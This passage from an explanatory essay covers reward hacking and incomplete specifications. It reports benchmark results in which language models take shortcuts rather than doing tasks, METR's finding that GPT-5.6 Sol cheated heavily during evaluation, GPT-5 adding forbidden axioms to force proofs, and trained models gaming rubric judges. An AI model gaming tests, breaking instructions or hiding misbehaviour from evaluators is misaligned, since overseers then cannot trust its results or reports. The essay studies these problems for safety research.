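The definition is also very strict, as they acknowledge, because it counts a score as hackable even if no realistic training process would find the bad behaviour. The theorem therefore shows that an incomplete specification almost never comes with a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often such specifications fail.

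### Skill and pressure in practice

Some early experiments showed the same rise and fall as the four goods, with the score and the true value rising together until the true value suddenly collapsed. Skalse and colleagues recount that Pan et al. wrote imperfect objectives for nine settings in 2022 and that optimizing them led to reward hacking in five. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Gao et al. on the effects of optimizing imperfect objectives harder, and also lists proposals for limiting a system's power to optimize.

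More recent studies compare language models. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as processing data or making a program faster, in which they could take shortcuts instead of doing the work. The exploit rate is the share of runs in which a model took a shortcut. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Tasks completed | Exploit rate | Exploit rate on harder versions |
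|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

Ability alone doesn't explain these rates. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 completed almost the same share of tasks, but o3 took shortcuts in about one run in eight and Opus took none. Training seems to matter more. The two DeepSeek models share a design and initial training, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 learned mainly from examples. Thaman treats the comparison as strong evidence of an association rather than a cause, because other parts of their later training also differed.

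Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found the same pattern in four pairs of open models. Each pair consisted of a model before and after training that used reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning. The trained model exploited flaws in its instructions or scoring 32% to 170% more often than the earlier version, depending on the pair. The average increase was 301% in coding settings and 43% in others, possibly because much of the training used mathematics and coding problems.

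Letting a model reason for longer had a weaker effect. All six models tested at both high and low reasoning effort exploited flaws more often at high effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more effort led to less exploitation. For two Claude models, the rate with no reasoning was at least as high as at any other effort level.

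*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that skill helps. It tested coding agents on 30 tasks, from writing a small data-format reader to writing an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately, but not a second set that checked whether the features worked together, as the task description required. Weaker and stronger models alike passed nearly all the visible tests. The stronger ones, as judged by a test of general knowledge, passed more of the hidden tests, so the gap between their two pass rates was smaller.

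Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, an agent built features that worked separately but failed together, which is partly a lack of skill. Either way, an expert who relies on the visible tests gets a false pass.

The gap grew by about 27 or 28 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

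More searching did not reliably close the gap between visible and hidden test scores, and sometimes it made the result worse. One search for a C compiler produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, and another program that passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected the second program because its visible score was higher.

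A stronger model's skill might make an old specification safer if the tasks stayed the same, but people tend to give stronger models harder tasks. In Thaman's experiment, honest solutions to the harder versions took a median of 23 actions instead of 12, while the available shortcuts stayed the same. None of the 13 models had a lower exploit rate on the harder versions, though the increases for the two newest Claude models were too small to be significant on their own. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark, found that hacking rates fell as Anthropic's reasoning models became more capable, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

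### From 11 hours to more than 270

A test of a model released in 2026 shows how much an incomplete specification can distort a measurement. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, gives models over 100 coding tasks and estimates a *50% time horizon*. This is the task length, measured in the time people need, at which a model succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the estimate depended mostly on how METR scored the attempts in which it had caught the model cheating.

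| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (the usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that the model was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 under the usual rule. An evaluator who accepted every pass would have credited it with tasks nearly seven working weeks long. Discarding the cheating attempts didn't solve the problem, because it left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

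METR considers none of the three estimates robust. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, but it believes prompts and task wording can affect such rates. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI, that the model was not far more capable than its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

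### The case for less concern

Models don't always exploit a gap when they could. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems written in English. The models had to translate the premises and conclusion into Lean, then prove the conclusion, disprove it, or report that they could do neither. A model that controls both the translation and the proof could make its work easier by mistranslating the problem, and Lean would accept the result.

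The researchers found no evidence that the models did this systematically. When a model was free to choose its answer, 94–98% of its "true" and "false" answers were correct, and it often reported that it could not decide. Even when the instructions named the answer to prove, the models usually reported failure if that answer was wrong. A language model examined 124 incorrect answers for the researchers and attributed only 29 to an unfaithful translation.

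Some pressure seemed to have an effect. When the prompt hinted that a literal translation might not be enough and gave no example of admitting failure, 35% of the incorrect answers came from unfaithful translations, compared with 16% otherwise. These percentages represent only 17 and 12 cases.

Dividing the work into two stages caused more problems. The model first translated the problem, then had to prove the translated version without changing it. GPT-5 added axioms during the proof in 107 of 909 runs, despite being told not to. In more than half of the cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. The model tended to do this after earlier proof attempts had failed. Comparing the two stages exposed every such change.

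DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the translation, but some of its translations were wrong from the start. In one problem, the premise was that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and the question was whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already mentioned the last Olympics, so the proof was trivial. The automated checks missed this error, so the study's reassuring figures may leave out other mistranslations. The study also tested only two models from 2025, on fairly short problems.

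Training and instructions can also reduce exploitation. Claude models had the lowest exploitation rates in the comparisons by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues and by Thaman. Giving a model a way to abandon an impossible task, or telling it not to exploit a particular weakness, reduced the rates substantially but not to zero. Such an instruction has limited use because someone who knows about a weakness can often repair it, while a way to give up helps even when nobody knows where the weaknesses are.

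If a model tries to do what the expert meant, an incomplete specification may be enough. But the expert then relies on the model's training to cover whatever the specification omits, and the checker can't confirm that the training did so.

### Why a theorem is safer than a program

An expert who states a theorem and asks for a proof usually wants to know whether the theorem is true. Every valid proof settles that, so the answer is no worse even though a stronger search may find a stranger proof. The specification covers the only one of the four goods that the expert is asking for.

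The formal statement of a theorem doesn't rule out a proof that is hard to read or far longer than it needs to be. Such a proof is harder to learn from, but the theorem is just as true.

A strong search might still find a bug in the kernel, but repairing it once protects every theorem. A misstated theorem is also a risk, but searching harder for a proof doesn't change what the statement means. That holds only if someone other than the model sets the statement and its definitions. The axioms that GPT-5 added show what can happen if nobody compares the finished proof with the original statement.

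Besides returning an answer, a program uses time and memory, writes files, sends messages and may spend money. A postcondition for a payroll program can require every employee's pay to be correct without restricting any of these effects. Suppose the program also keeps a record of every change for the auditors, which slows it down. If the specification doesn't require the record and the score rewards speed, a stronger optimizer is more likely than a weak one to discover that removing the record saves time.

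One remedy is to forbid the system to change anything the specification doesn't mention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a system can obey this rule and the objective values the mentioned attributes correctly, a higher score always means a higher true value. Some program verifiers enforce a version of the rule. In Dafny, a contract must list the existing objects in memory that a method may change, and the verifier rejects changes to any others. But Dafny's rule doesn't limit running time or control what happens after the program sends a message. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also expect it to be hard to make a system leave a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged.

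The rule can also prevent improvements. If the fourth good has to stay at 55 units, 45 are left for the other three. These are already split into 15 each, which is the best possible division, so the system can't improve the allocation. The expert would miss out on the gain from moving all four goods to 25 units each.

### Do the repairs come to an end?

When the task is sorting plain numbers, stronger optimizers do need more complete specifications, because the complete specification accepts no wrong output for a stronger model to find. The specification is more likely to keep needing repairs if the expert can't list in advance everything that matters.

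An expert can also change the objective as the work proceeds. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a series of incomplete objectives can lead to the best outcome if each one mentions only the attributes that currently matter most and least, and the system leaves the others alone. With the four goods, three rounds are enough:

1. Starting from 15, 15, 15 and 55, the expert mentions only the first and fourth goods. They end up with 35 each, and the true value rises from 12.13 to 12.53.
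2. The expert then mentions the first and second goods, which end up with 25 each. The true value rises to 12.70.
3. Finally, the expert mentions the third and fourth goods. All four now have 25 units, and the true value is 12.88.

Each objective mentions at most two goods, but the expert has to look at the result and write a new objective after every round. If the system can't be trusted to leave the other goods alone, the expert also has to step in before it goes too far. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee for that case requires the system to change the world slowly enough for people to react. A faster system would need more frequent attention, so the time the expert spends would not stay flat.

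A weaker guarantee can make the task finite. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking as optimizing a score until the true result is worse than that of an existing baseline, such as typical human driving. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) includes a theorem that rules out this kind of hacking for its repaired scores. An expert who only needs a system to do no worse than the current one could accept that guarantee, but a result can be better than the baseline and still be wrong.

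Some repairs have worked very well in experiments. When Thaman tightened the checks and restricted which files the models could read, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed almost as many tasks as before. Thaman expects that unless people keep improving these measures, they will become less effective as models find subtler exploits.

Zhao and colleagues got mixed results from adding tests. When they let agents see tests that combined several features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on a C compiler. It barely changed on several other tasks. More complete tests help much more when a model can do the work but lacks a clear target than when the work is beyond its ability.

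How quickly repairs taper off depends on how hard the remaining flaws are to find. If each one takes ten times as much searching as the one before, a thousandfold increase in search will uncover only three more. If hundreds of flaws are about equally hard to find, the same increase could uncover most of them. No study here measures which case better describes a realistic specification, and new tasks will bring new flaws either way.

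A fall in detected exploits is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that the specification is nearly complete, that models have stopped looking for flaws, or that they have become better at hiding what they do. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to evade detection. METR says that telling these possibilities apart requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which ordinary pre-release testing doesn't provide.

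## How much expert judgement outside mathematics and code can be written down?

A machine can settle a question alone only if the terms have agreed definitions, the evidence is available at the time of the check, and experts agree. For example, a pharmacy's computer can stop a prescription for more than 4 grams of paracetamol a day for an adult because grams and days have fixed meanings, the dose is on the prescription, and pharmacists agree about the limit. Even this rule has a gap, because the computer can't count the paracetamol in a cold remedy that nobody has recorded.

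A diagnosis is much harder to check. The deciding evidence may be a biopsy that nobody has done yet, or how the illness develops over the next month. Experts also disagree about the same evidence. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance overall, but only 48% on borderline cases. Written criteria don't always prevent disagreement. Clinicians have a list of criteria for major depression, but in field trials their agreement was only 0.28, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

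The best evidence about a research idea is whether other people build on it, but that may take years to find out. Until then, the field relies on reviewers. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

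A program can check that the cases cited in a legal argument exist and, given a formal version of a statute, work out what follows from agreed facts. But the argument may depend on what a court will count as "reasonable", and judges on the same court often disagree.

Experts can write down part of many judgements, but not always the part they care about most. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) reanalysed a small Korean study in which three readers scored 30 essays on 16 criteria. Essays by language models averaged 18.35 points out of 100 higher than essays by students, and spelling and appropriate register accounted for 8.19 of those points. The students had the highest or joint highest averages for creativity and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed only weakly on those scores.

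### HealthBench

A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good answer. If experts write the criteria and a language model decides whether an answer meets each one, the specification is explicit, but applying it still takes judgement.

OpenAI's HealthBench, the best-known example, has 5,000 health conversations and rubrics by 262 physicians with experience across 60 countries (*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain*, 2025). Each criterion has a statement and a number of points, which can be negative (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). If a user reports chest pain, for example, a rubric might give 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, 5 for asking when the pain began, and −8 for suggesting a relative's heart medicine. An answer that recommends both the ambulance and the medicine earns 2 of the 15 available points.

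The score depends heavily on the weights. If the same answer lost 12 points for the medicine, it would score below zero. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a rival benchmark, objects that people set HealthBench's weights by hand, without a clear rationale or a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the rubrics to grade Google's AI-written answers to medical questions. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were specific to one conversation, and the rest were *consensus criteria*, which many conversations share. A new set of questions would therefore need mostly new criteria, just as new programming tasks need new tests.

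To test the automatic grader, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements about whether answers met the 34 consensus criteria. GPT-4.1 judged the same answers and got a macro-F1 score of 0.709 against the physicians. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts, so a grader that always answered "met" would score only about 0.44, even though it would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts.

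GPT-4.1 did about as well as a typical physician. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports that it matched or exceeded the physicians' average agreement with one another in five of the seven themes and never ranked in the bottom third. A rerun in *Does the Citation Matter?* got almost the same score, 0.707. In a smaller comparison of 52 cases, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) found that its English-language graders scored lower against physicians (0.667 to 0.674) than physicians scored against one another (0.728).

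These results show that a model can stand in for one more physician on the consensus criteria. They don't directly test the conversation-specific criteria, which are the large majority. They also don't show that the verdicts are right, since physicians disagreed with one another on 22.5% of cases, and usually only two physicians judged each case.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of this disagreement. Differences in the physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The rest depended on the case or on chance, so retraining a few strict graders or rewriting a few bad criteria would probably not help much. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Giving graders the missing facts might therefore help, but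 most of the disagreement would remain, because missing context and ambiguous wording together explained only about 3% of the variation.

### Training on rubric scores

Rubrics let laboratories use reinforcement learning on questions without an answer key. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 1,000 others.

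| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| A judge model's rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| A judge's rating, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-drafted rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| A model-drafted rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics drafted by a model worked about as well as the human ones, but only when the model had a reference answer to work from. Experts can apparently supply an answer instead of criteria, but somebody still has to supply one or the other for each question. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse than separate rubrics for each question. GPT-4o-mini judged the answers in both training and testing in those experiments, so the trained model may have improved partly by learning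 what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared the training judge with a panel of three stronger models. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the judge had just begun to accept and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% during training when GPT-4o-mini was the judge for medical questions. It stayed between 15% and 21% with a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B.

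The judges often accepted an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, such as one that named a drug but omitted the dose. They also gave credit for claims that an answer only implied, or for statements that were on the right topic but didn't make the exact point required. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the stronger one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions.

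A stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the answers of the model trained with that judge on 85.8% of medical questions. Without the rubrics, it preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on including something and only 8.6% on avoiding errors or unwanted content. This resembles the earlier example of the missing fourth good, since the model gained by adding facts and lost little by adding wrong ones.

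Listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. HealthBench's human-written rubrics give more weight (22.5%) to things to avoid, but the trained model's answers showed the same pattern there. The evidence is limited because the panel also consists of language models and the researchers trained each version only once.

One proposed repair, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), hides a random selection of criteria at each training step so that the model doesn't keep training on the same list. Another, *RubricArmor* (2026), is meant to repair the rubric before training begins.

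Using a model as the checker also makes errors harder to correct. Unlike a buggy proof kernel, a judge model may confuse related medical concepts in only some answers, and there may be no single line of code to repair. Errors also add up across a rubric. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the panel on about 92% of medical criteria. If its errors were independent, it would judge every item in a 12-item rubric correctly only about 37% of the time. The total score could still be close, but an expert who needed to rely on every verdict would have to check many of them.

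### Rubrics without an expert

Experts would have much less to do if models could write good criteria from the question alone. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they can, using 1,147 pairs of answers. A judge had to pick the answer in each pair that people preferred. Experts wrote a few yes-or-no criteria for each question without seeing the answers.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Expert rubric |
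|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

The researchers chose difficult pairs, in which the worse answer was often longer or better formatted, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. Extra computing did not close the gap. When GPT-4o-mini drafted 32 rubrics per question instead of four, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%.

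In one case, a user asked how much 120,000 would produce in savings over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The experts' criteria required the answer to ask for the missing rate. The model wrote a rubric that checked the arithmetic, which would have been reasonable if the user had given a rate. Under that rubric, an answer that assumed 3% passed and one that asked for the rate failed.

Even with the experts' criteria, the judges were wrong about 15% of the time. One judge noted that an answer lacked the complete code the rubric required, then chose it anyway because it explained the problem better.

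*RubricRAG* (2026) similarly found that rubrics generated by a small model lacked the detailed clinical criteria in HealthBench's rubrics. *Rubricon* (2026) improves model-drafted rubrics automatically but still recommends that experts always review them, which it describes as far quicker than writing rubrics from scratch. As with program specifications, using a model mostly saves writing time.

### Good engineering, rejected research

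Kirgis and colleagues studied work for which nobody had a complete rubric. They gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables no longer resemble its earlier data. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to graphics processors.

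The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and provided code to reproduce every result. The authors nevertheless gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper on tables, objected that the agent had made "a huge leap" by concluding from a few unsuccessful signals that no such signal could work. Rerunning the code would not have exposed this problem, because reproducible results can still be too little evidence for a conclusion.

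Some requirements were easy to specify, such as the conference's nine-page limit, which both papers broke and a short script could have checked. The agents also had a NeurIPS review form and feedback from several AI reviewers. Their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same faults as the human experts. But it listed fatal faults alongside minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed someone to tell them which criticism meant starting again.

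Both papers were bad, so these AI reviews don't show whether the AI reviewers can recognize good research, which a checker for research would need to do.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The graders had also already answered the same questions their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar failures, but neither experiment used a model as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The result is better evidence about how much expert time it takes to judge research than about what agents will be able to do. The graders had spent months on these questions, and this kind of review takes days per paper, so the expert time needed grows with every paper the agents write.

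### Guaranteed safe AI

A much more ambitious proposal would specify what an AI system may do to the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, combine three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's surroundings respond to its actions.
- A *safety specification* describes what must not happen.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

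Suppose an AI system controls an electricity grid. The specification could forbid any line from carrying more current than it is rated for. The world model would cover a range of demand, weather and equipment faults. Before each change, the verifier would have to show that the chance of an overload in the next hour was below, say, one in a million. If it couldn't show this, a simpler backup controller would take over.

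Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough world model. Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs about the physical world apply only to simplified descriptions of it. For example, engineers could prove things about the Perseverance Mars lander's software, but not that the landing would succeed or that a transistor wouldn't fail. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used testing library, says in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the model matches reality. He also criticizes a related proposal to make DNA synthesis machines prove that their products are safe for humans, because biologists don't understand enough about human cells to define "safe" formally.

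*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be vague as long as it is never wrong. For example, it doesn't have to predict an exact temperature if it correctly predicts that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. Engineers can monitor the real system and switch to a backup when the system's behaviour departs from the model. They can also limit a guarantee to a short period and renew it.

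For DNA, the proponents suggest a narrower test than simulating a whole body. A program would check whether any protein in a virus could help it enter a human cell, and block the virus if so. They accept that this specification is too strong, because it would also block some useful gene therapies. It would also be too weak if the aim were to prevent harm to people in general, since a virus that destroyed a staple crop could pass. A specification can be easier to write if it is allowed to reject some harmless viruses, but experts still have to decide which harms it should cover and whether the model of protein behaviour is sound.

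Machines have become much better at proving theorems. The proponents' reply cites a rise from 26% to 63% in one year on miniF2F, a collection of competition problems, and Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came two years after the original proposal. Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, but he argued that many of the greatest difficulties come earlier, in modelling and specification. An engineer can't use a better prover to discover that a grid model has left out a type of fault.

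The proponents expect AI to help with this too, by drafting parts of the model and finding surprising cases for people to consider. The AI could make mistakes or act against its users' interests, so they don't want to automate the work fully, and they want human experts to be able to audit the models. Once experts have validated a model of a power grid, they could use it to check many different AI systems. The proponents think the method is most promising in areas that scientists already understand well, such as power grids and supply chains. They consider it poorly suited to problems that depend on what individual people do, and don't think it is a promising way to make chatbots safe, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety.
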